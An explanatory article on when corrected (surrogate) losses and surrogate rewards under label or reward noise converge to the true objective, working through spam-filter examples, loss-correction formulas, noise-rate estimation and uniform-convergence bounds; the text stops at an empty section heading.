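# When empirical surrogate risk and surrogate rewards converge to the true objective

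## What are the true objective and its empirical surrogate?

A machine learning system improves by optimising a number. In supervised learning, the number measures how badly the system predicts labels that people have attached to examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it measures how much reward the system collects by acting. This number often differs from the one that matters because labellers make mistakes, sensors give wrong readings, and programs that mark a language model's answers right or wrong get some of them wrong. The learner then optimises a surrogate for the true objective. Someone who knows how often each kind of error occurs can sometimes correct the observations so that they equal the truth on average. Whether optimising the corrected observations then leads to the true optimum depends on the kind of error, the kind of learner and the amount of data.

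### A spam filter with some wrong labels

The designers of a spam filter collect some emails, ask people to label each one "spam" or "not spam", and fit a classifier to the result. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) uses this task as its example of label noise, because people who label email by hand sometimes make mistakes. The false-negative rate *a* is the probability that a spam message gets the label "not spam", and the false-positive rate *b* is the probability that a legitimate message gets the label "spam". Suppose *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, which are high error rates but make the arithmetic easy to follow. The probability of a "spam" label is then 0.1 for legitimate mail and 0.7 for spam, a difference of only 0.6. This difference is J = 1 − *a* − *b*, known as Youden's index, and it is the share of the true signal that survives the noise.

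A loss is the penalty for one prediction. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a predictor *f* is its expected loss over the whole distribution from which the emails come:

R(*f*) = E[ loss(*f*(X), Y) ],

where X is an email and Y its true label. Under the 0–1 loss, risk is the share of all such email that the filter gets wrong. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the distribution. The designers can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the examples they hold. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from some class of candidate predictors, the one with the lowest empirical risk. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set the principle out in 1991 and pointed out that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it.

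When some labels are flipped, the ordinary empirical risk estimates the risk measured against the noisy labels instead of the true ones. Suppose 60% of the messages containing a certain phrase are spam, so the best policy is to block them. If labellers mark 70% of spam and 10% of legitimate messages as "spam", they will mark a message containing the phrase as "spam" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. A filter that follows the majority of the labels will let these messages through, and collecting more emails labelled this way won't correct the mistake.

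Standard learning theory treats label noise as part of the data distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf, for example, do not distinguish labels that are uncertain because someone made an error from labels that are uncertain because the classes overlap. The risk they minimise is therefore the risk of disagreeing with the labels people actually give. Someone who wants to stop spam, rather than predict how people will label it, has to distinguish a clean distribution from a noisy one. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) makes this distinction and assumes that labels flip at rates that depend on the true class and add up to less than one.

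### Bias and variance

The bias of an estimator is its expected value minus the true value, and its variance measures how widely it scatters around its own mean. The uncorrected loss in the spam example is biased. When the filter marks a real spam message as spam, the true loss is 0, but the label disagrees 30% of the time, so the observed loss averages 0.3 and the bias is +0.3. When the filter marks a legitimate message as spam, the true loss is 1 but the observed loss averages 0.9, so the bias is −0.1. *Bias-Variance Tradeoff* also treats bias as a function of the unknown true value, and calls an estimator unbiased only if its bias is zero for every possible true value. A correction must therefore remove the bias for both spam and legitimate mail without using the true class, which is unknown. A corrected loss does this by combining the losses under both possible labels, with weights that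 depend on *a* and *b*, but it has higher variance than the uncorrected loss.

Learning theorists also use "bias" for something else. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf split a predictor's excess risk over the best conceivable predictor into two parts:

excess risk = (risk of the chosen predictor − lowest risk in the class) + (lowest risk in the class − lowest risk of any predictor).

They call these the estimation error and the approximation error, and report that statisticians know them as variance and bias. Correcting labels does not reduce this kind of bias, because a filter that can only draw straight lines cannot match a curved boundary, however accurate its labels are. Below, "bias" always means the bias of an estimator.

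### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Natarajan and colleagues list three numbers that belong to any predictor once its designers have corrected the loss:

- the sample average, which is the mean corrected loss on the noisy examples in hand;
- the noisy expectation, which is the expected corrected loss under the noisy distribution;
- the clean risk, which is the expected ordinary loss under the true labels.

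The designers want the clean risk but can compute only the sample average. Unbiasedness makes the noisy expectation exactly equal to the clean risk for every predictor, regardless of how many emails are collected. The gap between the sample average and the noisy expectation comes from random sampling and shrinks toward zero as the designers collect more data.

The designers need both the right values for *a* and *b* and enough data. If the values are wrong, more data will bring the sample average closer to a noisy expectation that differs from the clean risk. The right values make the noisy expectation correct, but with only fifty emails the sample average may still be far from it.

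### What changes when the learner acts

In CartPole, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, a program has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. The action is the program's choice, here a push to the left or right. The reward is +1 for every step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

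The return is the total reward from some point onward, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. At γ = 0.9, an endless run of +1 rewards has a return of 10. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, and a Q-function does the same for each pair of a state and a first action. Here, regret means the true expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy obtained, as in *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The best return is constant, so minimising regret is the same as maximising return. *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses another common definition, which sums the shortfall over every episode of training and so includes the learner's early mistakes.

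In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020), the learner receives only a noisy version of the true reward. A confusion matrix gives the probability that each true reward is observed as each possible reward. In the CartPole experiments, some +1 rewards are observed as −1, so there are false negatives but no false positives. The motivating example is a robot whose sensors report rewards inaccurately because temperature and lighting affect them.

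In reinforcement learning, unlike in the spam filter example, the learner's policy affects which data it collects. Supervised learning theory assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the filter's classifications don't influence which emails arrive next. A CartPole policy that always pushes left will collect plenty of data about falling poles and almost none about balanced ones. The same labelled emails can be used to evaluate every candidate filter, but data from one policy may be of little use for estimating another policy's return. Errors can also compound, because a wrong reward early on changes what the learner does and therefore what it observes later. Wang and colleagues describe this accumulation of errors as a main difficulty of the problem.

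### Three meanings of "surrogate", and the claim

The word "surrogate" has three uses in this literature, and the first has no connection with noise. The 0–1 loss jumps between two values, which makes it hard to minimise, so practitioners minimise a smoother or convex function such as the logistic loss. What licenses the swap is a property called classification calibration. Natarajan and colleagues define it by the existence of a convex, invertible, nondecreasing function ψ with ψ(0) = 0 such that

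ψ(excess 0–1 risk) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

When the right-hand side goes to zero, so does the excess classification error. Designers need such a loss even when every label is correct.

"Surrogate" can also mean a loss corrected for noise. Both meanings can apply to the same loss, since Natarajan and colleagues start with a convex surrogate and then correct it. They mostly call the result a "proxy" loss, but "corrected loss" is less ambiguous.

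The third use is for rewards. Wang and colleagues reserve "surrogate reward" for a reward, computed from the noisy observation, whose average over the noise equals the true reward. A proxy reward is any reward that someone optimises in place of the true one, without that guarantee. To reduce variance, Wang and colleagues also suggest blending the surrogate reward with the uncorrected one. They correctly label the blend a "proxy", since it is generally biased.

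Wang and colleagues show that their surrogate reward is unbiased in the two-valued case, then remark that in supervised learning this property "guarantees convergence". As data accumulate, the empirical surrogate risk (the sample average above) approaches its expectation, which equals the true risk. They give this as the intuition for using surrogate rewards in RL algorithms.

The claim about the number is correct under their noise model, but it doesn't establish whether the predictor with the lowest number is any good. The step to reinforcement learning is also an analogy, but Wang and colleagues don't rely on it. They prove separately that Q-learning, an algorithm that updates its estimate of the Q-function after each step, reaches the optimum with surrogate rewards.

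### What exactly converges

If a predictor is chosen before looking at any data, its empirical risk converges to its true risk by the law of large numbers. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the standard bound on the rate for losses between 0 and 1. With *n* examples, the probability that the two risks differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2*n*ε²). For 1,000 emails and a difference of 0.05, this is about 1.3%. Corrected losses have a wider range, so the same precision requires more emails, but the same argument applies. Natarajan and colleagues state explicitly that the corrected average converges "for any fixed" predictor.

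Empirical risk minimisation picks its predictor because it did well on this particular sample, so the bound, which assumes a predictor fixed in advance, no longer applies. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate the problem with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, labelled without noise as −1 below one half and +1 above it. Their classifier memorises the training labels and predicts +1 for every other input. Its empirical risk is 0 and its true risk is 1/2, however many examples it memorises.

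Uniform convergence rules this out. It means that the largest gap between empirical and true risk, over all predictors in the class, shrinks to zero as the sample grows. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) describes it as a guarantee that the sample will probably be representative for every predictor simultaneously, so that whichever one the learner picks, its empirical risk is close to its true risk. Vapnik showed that uniform convergence is both necessary and sufficient for empirical risk minimisation to be consistent. Sterkenburg thinks the framework is still worth defending, but grants that it seems unable to explain why deep neural networks do well on new data.

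A learning method is consistent if the true risk of the predictor it chooses converges to the lowest true risk in the class. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) lists this separately from convergence of the chosen predictor's empirical risk to that same value. The memorising classifier shows why both conditions are needed. If the class contains every possible function, the lowest true risk is 0, and the memoriser's empirical risk is also 0. Its empirical risk therefore matches the lowest true risk, even though it classifies new examples no better than a coin toss.

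Even consistency is a weaker guarantee than it seems. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), a later paper on regularization with the same main title as Sterkenburg's, stresses that consistency gives no control over the speed of convergence, since the amount of data needed depends on the unknown distribution. Pure memorisation can itself be consistent when the same inputs keep coming back, which they do not in the example above.

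### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Every kind of convergence described so far relies on redrawn errors, meaning errors that are drawn anew at each observation. For example, if a robot's reward sensor flips each reading independently with 30% probability, the majority of 25 readings of the same reward is wrong less than 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues use this to estimate unknown noise rates. They treat the majority vote over repeated observations of the same state and action as the true reward, then count how often the observations disagree with it.

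A persistent error recurs every time the same input or output is scored. For example, a program that checks arithmetic answers by comparing text might expect "0.5" and reject "1/2". It would reject "1/2" again in each of a thousand rescorings, so treating the majority vote as the correct score would give an estimated error rate of zero.

A flipped label in the spam data stays wrong however often the file is reread, but the error still counts as redrawn if each labelling mistake is independent of the last, because new emails will then average it out. Suppose instead that the labellers make no random mistakes on legitimate mail but mark every newsletter from one shop as spam, and that these newsletters make up a tenth of legitimate mail. The false-positive rate *b* is still 0.1, so the two cases look the same in a table of error rates. But the corrected average will now rank a filter that blocks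 the newsletters above one that delivers them, and more data will only make that ranking firmer.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on an assumption of this kind. Everitt and colleagues had earlier proved, in a "no free lunch" theorem, that corruption can mislead every agent if nothing is assumed about how rewards become corrupted. Wang and colleagues say their result does not contradict this theorem because they assume that the noise is random and follows a confusion matrix.

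## How can a noisy label give an unbiased estimate of the true loss?

Take one email and a filter's prediction for it. Let L₊ be the loss on that prediction if the email is spam, and L₋ the loss if it is legitimate. The designers see only the label, with its error rates *a* on spam and *b* on legitimate mail, so they look for two substitute losses, c₊ for when the label is "spam" and c₋ for when it is "not spam", whose average over the labelling errors equals the true loss in either case. Each true class gives one equation:

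(1 − *a*)·c₊ + *a*·c₋ = L₊ if the email is spam,

*b*·c₊ + (1 − *b*)·c₋ = L₋ if it is legitimate.

Natarajan and colleagues obtain their corrected loss by solving this pair. Multiply the first equation by 1 − *b* and the second by *a*, then subtract. The c₋ terms cancel, and c₊ keeps the factor (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab*, which simplifies to 1 − *a* − *b*, or J. Eliminating c₊ instead gives the mirror formula:

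c₊ = [(1 − *b*)·L₊ − *a*·L₋] / (1 − *a* − *b*),

c₋ = [(1 − *a*)·L₋ − *b*·L₊] / (1 − *a* − *b*).

The same algebra, with rewards in place of losses, gives the surrogate reward of Wang and colleagues. The algebra fails only when J = 0, because spam and legitimate mail are then equally likely to be labeled "spam", so the labels carry no information about whether a message is spam.

With *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.1 and the 0–1 loss, the corrected losses are:

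| Filter's decision | Label "spam" | Label "not spam" | Average if spam | Average if legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | −0.286 | 1.143 | 0 | 1 |
| Deliver | 1.286 | −0.143 | 1 | 0 |

For a spam message that the filter blocks, the average is 0.8 × (−0.286) + 0.2 × 1.143 = 0, which is the true loss. The negative entry is unavoidable. One correct block in five meets a wrong label and costs 1.143, so the other four must cost less than nothing for the average to come out at zero. (Negative losses also give a flexible model an extra way to overfit.)

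The corrections grow as J shrinks. At *a* = *b* = 0.45, the formula multiplies the two losses by 5.5 and −4.5. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) object in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* that such weights are too unstable to be useful. They instead weight each loss by the probability that its class is the true one given the label. Here, those weights would be 0.55 and 0.45 if the classes are equally common. They are stable and worked better in the paper's experiments, but they make the loss biased.

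Correction can also make a convex loss non-convex, and so harder to minimise, because the formula subtracts one loss from another and the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. The logistic loss stays convex after correction. If *t* is the filter's score, with positive scores meaning spam, the loss is log(1 + e^(−*t*)) on spam and log(1 + e^*t*) on legitimate mail, and these differ by *t*. The corrected loss for a "spam" label is therefore the ordinary logistic loss minus (*a*/J)·*t*, and subtracting a linear function from a convex function leaves it convex. Natarajan and colleagues prove the same for any convex loss whose second derivative is the same under both labels. The hinge loss used in support vector machines does not meet this condition.

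*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) extends the point about straight lines. For linear models and losses of this type, the labels affect the empirical risk only through one vector, the average of label times input, with labels coded as +1 and −1. An unbiased estimate of that vector from noisy labels is therefore enough to correct the entire objective.

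### More than two classes

With *k* classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix C, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an example of class *i* gets label *j*. If ℓ is the column of *k* possible losses for one prediction, the two equations above become *k* equations, C·c = ℓ, and the corrected losses are c = C⁻¹ℓ. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this backward correction because it goes one step back through the noise. They warn that inverting a nearly singular matrix can cause numerical problems, and suggest mixing C with the identity matrix first. This makes the weights smaller, but the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

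The matrix does not have to be square. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) shows that an unbiased loss exists for any corruption that some linear map can undo, even if the set of possible observations differs from the set of true labels. Suppose labellers make no mistakes but skip 60% of the spam and 20% of the legitimate mail, so there are two true classes and three possible observations. One valid correction divides the loss by 0.4 on messages labelled spam and by 0.8 on messages labelled legitimate, and assigns zero loss to unlabelled messages.

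### Passing the prediction through the noise

Forward correction adjusts the model's prediction rather than the labels. Suppose a model gives an email probability *p* of being spam. At *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the probability that a labeller will mark it "spam" is 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.7*p*. The designers use this probability to compute the ordinary logarithmic loss on the observed label. If the model is certain an email is spam but the label is "not spam", the loss is −log 0.2, about 1.6, whereas the uncorrected loss would be infinite. The corrected loss is never negative, and computing it doesn't require inverting a matrix.

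Forward correction gives a biased estimate of the true loss. When the model correctly gives a message probability 1 of being spam, the true loss is 0 but the forward-corrected loss averages 0.50, because even a perfect model cannot predict the labelling errors. Patrini and colleagues prove that the minimiser still stays the same. The expected logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities of the noisy labels match the real ones, and since C is invertible, only the true class probabilities produce that match. The proof assumes the model can be any function, so the guarantee does not extend to a model too simple to represent the true probabilities, whereas backward correction preserves the risk of every predictor.

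In practice forward correction usually did better. Patrini and colleagues trained image classifiers after moving 60% of the labels in selected classes to a similar class, for example from 2 to 7, and measured accuracy (in %) on clean test images:

| Data set | No correction | Backward, true rates | Forward, true rates | Backward, estimated rates | Forward, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
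| MNIST (digits) | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 14-layer network | 57.6 | 75.2 | 84.5 | 66.7 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 18.5 | 15.9 |

On CIFAR-100, forward correction with the true noise rates almost matches the 68.5% accuracy that the same network reached on clean labels. Patrini and colleagues think the gap between forward and backward correction comes from numerical or optimisation problems, because both are optimal in theory with unlimited data. The gap between using true and estimated noise rates is larger.

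Forward correction can also overfit. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes a remedy based on the floor just described. If even a perfect model must average a loss of 0.50 on spam, a training loss well below that means the model is memorising labelling errors, so the method sets a lower bound on the training loss.

### Reweighting the errors

Natarajan and colleagues have another method that keeps the noisy labels and changes only the price of each kind of error. Delivering a message labelled "spam" costs 1 − α, and blocking a message labelled "not spam" costs α, where

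α = (1 − *a* + *b*)/2.

Let η be the probability that a given email is truly spam. Its probability of being labelled "spam" is then Jη + *b*. Delivering it costs (1 − α)(Jη + *b*) on average and blocking it costs α(1 − Jη − *b*). The difference is Jη + *b* − α, which equals J(η − ½) once the value of α goes in. Under clean labels and the ordinary 0–1 loss, the difference would be 2(η − ½). The two always have the same sign, and one is J/2 times the other. Averaged over all email, this gives their Theorem 9:

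weighted noisy error = (J/2) × clean error + a constant that does not depend on the filter.

The filter that minimises one side therefore also minimises the other. In the earlier example (*a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1), 60% of the messages with a certain phrase were spam, but only 46% were labelled as spam. The reweighted rule correctly blocks these messages because α = 0.4 and 46% exceeds 40%.

This method works with the hinge loss, because multiplying a convex loss by a positive weight keeps it convex. It also needs only one number, α, which Natarajan and colleagues tune by cross-validation. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends both of their methods to goals other than accuracy, such as the average of the success rates on the two classes, which suits problems where one class is rare.

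### Losses that need no correction

When *a* = *b*, α is ½ and the 0–1 loss needs no reweighting at all. The reason is that the 0–1 losses under the two labels always add up to 1. Call a loss symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to a constant K, whatever the prediction. With two classes and a uniform error rate *a*, the expected noisy loss is

(1 − *a*)·ℓ + *a*·(K − ℓ) = (1 − 2*a*)·ℓ + *a*K,

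where ℓ is the true loss. For *a* below ½ this is an increasing straight-line function of the true loss, so it ranks all predictors in the same order, in any class of models, and nobody has to know *a*. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends the result to *k* classes, for uniform error rates below (*k* − 1)/*k*. With ten classes, up to 90% of the labels can be wrong. The guarantee weakens when the rate varies between classes or examples, and then holds in full only if some predictor has a true risk of zero.

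Most convex losses are not symmetric. If a convex loss ℓ(*t*) satisfies the symmetry condition ℓ(*t*) = K − ℓ(−*t*), the left side is convex and the right side is concave, so the loss must be a straight line. That leaves the "unhinged" loss 1 − *t*, which is the hinge loss without its flat part.

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, show how badly an ordinary convex loss can fail without correction. They consider every smooth, convex, non-increasing loss that slopes downward at zero and tends to zero for confident correct answers. The logistic loss is one, and so is the exponential loss behind AdaBoost, a popular algorithm that combines many weak classifiers. Their data set has four examples in the plane, all truly positive:

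- one at (1, 0);
- two at (*s*, −*s*), for a small positive number *s*;
- one at (*s*, 5*s*).

A linear classifier that uses only the first coordinate gets all four examples right. But if each label is flipped with any fixed probability between 0 and ½, however small, there is a value of *s* for which the linear classifier with the lowest expected noisy loss gets the two examples at (*s*, −*s*) wrong, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

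For the logistic loss with 10% of labels flipped and *s* = 0.02, the best weights on the two coordinates are about 2.5 and 9.3. A large first weight would produce a high loss whenever the example at (1, 0) carries a negative label. With the first weight limited, the loss on the example at (*s*, 5*s*) is the easiest to reduce, and reducing it pushes the second weight up. The two examples at (0.02, −0.02) then score about −0.14 and are misclassified. These weights minimize the expected loss, so more data will not fix the error. Correcting the loss helps because the expected corrected loss equals the clean logistic risk, which can approach zero only if all four examples are classified correctly.

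Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, trace the failure in this example to the restriction to linear classifiers. They show that an algorithm minimising the same kind of convex loss on the same data finds the optimal predictor at any noise level below one half if it builds, for instance, decision trees. A tree can give each point its own score, and most of the labels at each point are still positive. Long and Servedio had already noted that their argument needs linear hypotheses. So the counterexample shows that mild random noise can make convex losses fail with linear classifiers, but it doesn't rule out convex losses for more flexible models.

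The unhinged loss avoids this problem but has another. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) describes a data set that a line separates perfectly, yet on which the unhinged loss gives a linear classifier with 50% error even when every label is correct. The loss is robust only in the sense that noise doesn't make the result worse.

A similar problem arises in deep learning, where the mean absolute error, which is symmetric, resists label noise but trains slowly and tends to underfit. Much of the later research looks for losses that keep this robustness but fit better. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) relaxes the symmetry condition, requiring only that the loss favour the most probable label, as the 0–1 loss does.

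Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) observe in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* that every loss splits uniquely, up to constants, into a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label. Subtracting the average loss over all labels leaves the symmetric part. For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, this gives a multi-class version of the unhinged loss, which they blend with the mean absolute error to control how easily the network trains.

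A large network can still memorise wrong labels, because the theorems concern minimisers of the expected loss, not of the loss on a finite sample. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) plot test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for two well-known robust losses. Accuracy rises quickly early in training, then levels off or falls under several kinds of noise.

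### What happens when the rates are wrong

Suppose the designers put estimates *â* and *b̂* into the formula while the true rates are *a* and *b*, and let Ĵ = 1 − *â* − *b̂*. Averaging the miscorrected losses over the true noise gives

L₊ + (*a* − *â*)(L₋ − L₊)/Ĵ on spam,

L₋ + (*b* − *b̂*)(L₊ − L₋)/Ĵ on legitimate mail.

The second term in each line is the bias, which is proportional to the error in the rate for that class and is magnified by a small Ĵ. With many classes, the bias is (CĈ⁻¹ − I)ℓ, where Ĉ is the estimated matrix and I is the identity.

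Let the true rates be 0.2 and 0.1 and the estimates 0.1 and 0.1. The average loss for blocking a spam message is now 0.125 instead of 0, and for delivering it, 0.875 instead of 1. The average losses for legitimate mail don't change. The filter with the lowest expected loss should block every email that is more likely than not to be spam, but it now blocks only emails whose spam probability exceeds 57%.

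Some errors in the estimated rates don't change the final decisions. For the 0–1 loss and an unrestricted filter, the cut-off depends on the estimates only through *b̂* − *â*, so overestimating both rates by 0.1 changes the reported risk but not which emails the filter blocks. Natarajan and colleagues tested their methods on six benchmark data sets with equal true rates, misstating both by the same amount, from 0.1 to 0.4. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the accuracy with the true rates. This suggests that equal errors in both rates do little harm, but it is much weaker evidence that an error in only one rate is harmless.

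### Where the rates come from

An anchor point is an example that certainly belongs to one class. If an email is certainly spam, the probability that labellers mark it "not spam" is *a*. Patrini and colleagues look for anchor points without using any clean labels. They train a network on the noisy data and, for each label, pick the example with the highest predicted probability of that label. They then use the network's predicted label probabilities for that example as a row of C.

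The method assumes that the examples most likely to carry a label really belong to that class. In the digits test above, 60% of the 5s were labeled "6" and 60% of the 6s were labeled "5", so the images most likely to carry the label "5" were 6s. This probably explains much of the drop from true to estimated rates in the table.

Estimating the label-noise transition matrix from a single example is also unreliable. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out that the error in a predicted probability at one point can shrink very slowly with more data when the inputs have many dimensions. They instead select the small share of examples that a classifier most confidently assigns to a class, and count the labels in that group. The random part of the error then shrinks in proportion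 to one over the square root of the number of examples selected. They say their finite-sample guarantees for estimating the matrix are the first.

A bias remains if no group is pure. If the most spam-like group of emails is only 95% spam, then at *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1 labellers mark 76.5% of it "spam", and the estimate of *a* converges to 0.235.

Trusted labels make it possible to measure C instead of guessing it. For Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with noisy labels, Patrini and colleagues had 50,000 images with both a noisy and a curated label, and computed C by comparing the two. The curated images improved accuracy more when used for training than when used to measure the noise. Forward correction with the measured C raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, while training on the curated images alone reached 75.2%, and forward correction followed by further training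 on those images reached 80.4%.

If several annotators label each example, we can also estimate each annotator's confusion matrix from their disagreements. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to do this by alternately estimating the true labels and the matrices. With one label per example there are no disagreements, so the method estimates that every annotator is perfect. Khetan and colleagues avoid this by comparing each annotator's labels with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels, which works if each annotator labels enough examples. Both methods assume that annotators make errors independently, so if all annotators make the same mistake, the methods treat it as the true label.

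The noise rates cannot be identified without anchor points, trusted labels, repeated labels or some other assumption. Suppose the share of "spam" labels ranges from 10% on some kinds of email to 80% on others. One explanation is that some emails are certainly spam and others certainly legitimate, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1. Another is that the labellers never err and the emails themselves are ambiguous, with spam probabilities between 10% and 80%. No amount of noisy data can distinguish the two explanations, but they lead to different decisions about an email that gets the label "spam" 47% of the time. Under the first, the cut-off is 45% and the email is blocked; under the second, the cut-off is 50% and it is let through.

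Scott and colleagues rule out such ties by assuming "mutual irreducibility", meaning that neither class's distribution of emails can be written as a mixture that includes the other's. This assumption cannot be confirmed from the noisy labels, so it has to come from knowledge of the problem.

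## When does minimising the empirical surrogate risk also minimise the true risk?

Even with the right values of *a* and *b*, the average corrected loss is guaranteed to converge to the clean risk only for a filter chosen before seeing the emails. Training selects a filter because its average on these particular emails is low, which may be due to chance.

The memorising classifier from the first section is the extreme case, and correcting for noisy labels widens the gap between its empirical and true risk. With *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.1 and equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, a filter that repeats the noisy labels has a corrected loss of −0.286 on the 45% of emails labelled "spam" and −0.143 on the rest, or about −0.21 on average. A perfect filter has an average corrected loss of about 0. Empirical risk minimisation over all possible filters therefore selects the memoriser over the perfect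 filter.

Restricting the class of filters is what makes uniform convergence possible. The proof is easiest when the class is a finite list.

### Choosing from a finite list

Let *a* = *b*, and suppose one of the N filters on the list is perfect. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, works through a theorem that Angluin and Laird proved for this case in 1988. The 0–1 loss needs no correction when the rates are equal, so the designers simply count how often each filter disagrees with the labels. By the formula for symmetric losses, the perfect filter disagrees with a share *a* of the labels and a filter with true error ε with a share *a* + (1 − 2*a*)ε, a difference of (1 − 2*a*)ε. If every observed disagreement rate lies within half of that difference of its expected value, no filter with a true error of ε or more can come out lowest. For a single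 filter, Hoeffding's inequality (the bound for a fixed predictor given earlier) puts the probability of a larger deviation at no more than 2·exp(−*n*ε²(1 − 2*a*)²/2). The probability that at least one of the N filters deviates is at most N times as large. Keeping it below δ requires

*n* ≥ 2·ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2*a*)²).

The number of emails needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. At δ = 0.05, going from a thousand filters to a million takes 65% more emails. The designers don't need to know *a* in advance, because if the list contains a perfect filter, the lowest disagreement rate on the list converges to *a*.

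### Choosing from an infinite class

A linear filter has real-valued weights, so there are infinitely many of them and adding up their failure probabilities is useless. Natarajan and colleagues instead measure how flexible the class is by its Rademacher complexity. Toss a fair coin for each email and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then

Rad(F) = E[ max over *f* in F of (1/*n*)·Σ σᵢ·*f*(Xᵢ) ].

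This quantity measures how closely, on average, the best-matching member of the class F can follow pure noise. It is 0 for a class with one member. For the class of all functions with values ±1, which includes the memoriser, it is 1 if no input repeats, because every sequence of tosses has a member that matches it. For linear filters whose weight vector has length at most W, on inputs of length at most X, it is at most WX/√*n*, which shrinks as the amount of data grows.

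Lemma 2 of Natarajan and colleagues bounds the largest gap, over the whole class, between the sample average and the noisy expectation. The proof starts with symmetrisation, which introduces a second, independent sample of *n* noisy emails. On average, the largest gap between the first sample and the expectation is no bigger than the largest gap between the two samples. Swapping the *i*-th emails of the two samples reverses the sign of the difference between their losses but leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so a coin toss can decide each swap. The average largest gap is therefore at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the corrected losses.

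That bounds the average of the largest gap over possible samples, but the designers have only one sample. Replacing one email changes the largest gap by at most the range of the corrected loss divided by *n*, so the gap is rarely far from its average. Allowing for this deviation adds a term proportional to 1/√*n* to the bound.

The remaining step, contraction, gets from the complexity of the losses to that of the filters. Suppose the ordinary loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than L times the change in the filter's score. Applying such a loss to every filter multiplies the complexity by at most L. The corrected loss for a "spam" label is (1 − *b*)/J times one loss minus *a*/J times the other, so its slope is at most (1 − *b* + *a*)L/J. The label "not spam" gives (1 − *a* + *b*)L/J. The larger of the two is

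L_c = (1 + |*a* − *b*|)·L / (1 − *a* − *b*).

With probability at least 1 − δ, according to the lemma as printed, the largest gap is at most

2·L_c·Rad(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)).

Theorem 3 turns this into a guarantee for the filter that training returns. Let *f̂* have the lowest sample average in the class and *f*\* the lowest clean risk. Because the noisy expectation equals the clean risk for every filter, the excess clean risk of *f̂* over *f*\* is the sum of three differences:

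- noisy expectation of *f̂* − sample average of *f̂*;
- sample average of *f̂* − sample average of *f*\*;
- sample average of *f*\* − noisy expectation of *f*\*.

The middle term is zero or negative because *f̂* minimises the sample average. Each of the other two terms is at most the largest gap, so the excess clean risk is at most twice that gap. Only the first term needs uniform convergence. The ordinary law of large numbers is enough for the last term because the filter *f*\* does not depend on the sample.

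### A missing factor

The second term of Lemma 2 is too small as printed. It is right for a loss with a range of 1, but it omits the factor (1 + |*a* − *b*|)/J by which correction widens that range.

A class with one member shows the error. Its only filter is always right, and the labels have flip rates of 45% on both sides. The filter's corrected 0–1 loss is −4.5 when the label is right and 5.5 when it is wrong, which averages to 0 with a standard deviation of about 5. (A Lipschitz loss that takes the values 0 and 1 at the filter's scores gives the same result.) Over 10,000 emails, the sample average has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The Rademacher complexity is 0, so the printed lemma implies that the gap stays below 0.012 with 95% probability, but it exceeds 0.012 about 80% of the time.

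For an ordinary loss with a range of 1, the largest gap is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

2·L_c·Rad(F) + [(1 + |*a* − *b*|)/(1 − *a* − *b*)]·√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)).

The 2 inside the logarithm accounts for gaps in both directions. Natarajan and colleagues repeat the smaller term in their 2018 paper on cost-sensitive learning, whereas the bound that van Rooyen and Williamson prove for finite classes does grow with the size of the corrected loss. The slip does not change the main conclusion, because both terms still go to zero as *n* grows. L_c already contained the same factor, so the overall dependence on J is also as Natarajan and colleagues stated.

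### What label noise costs in data

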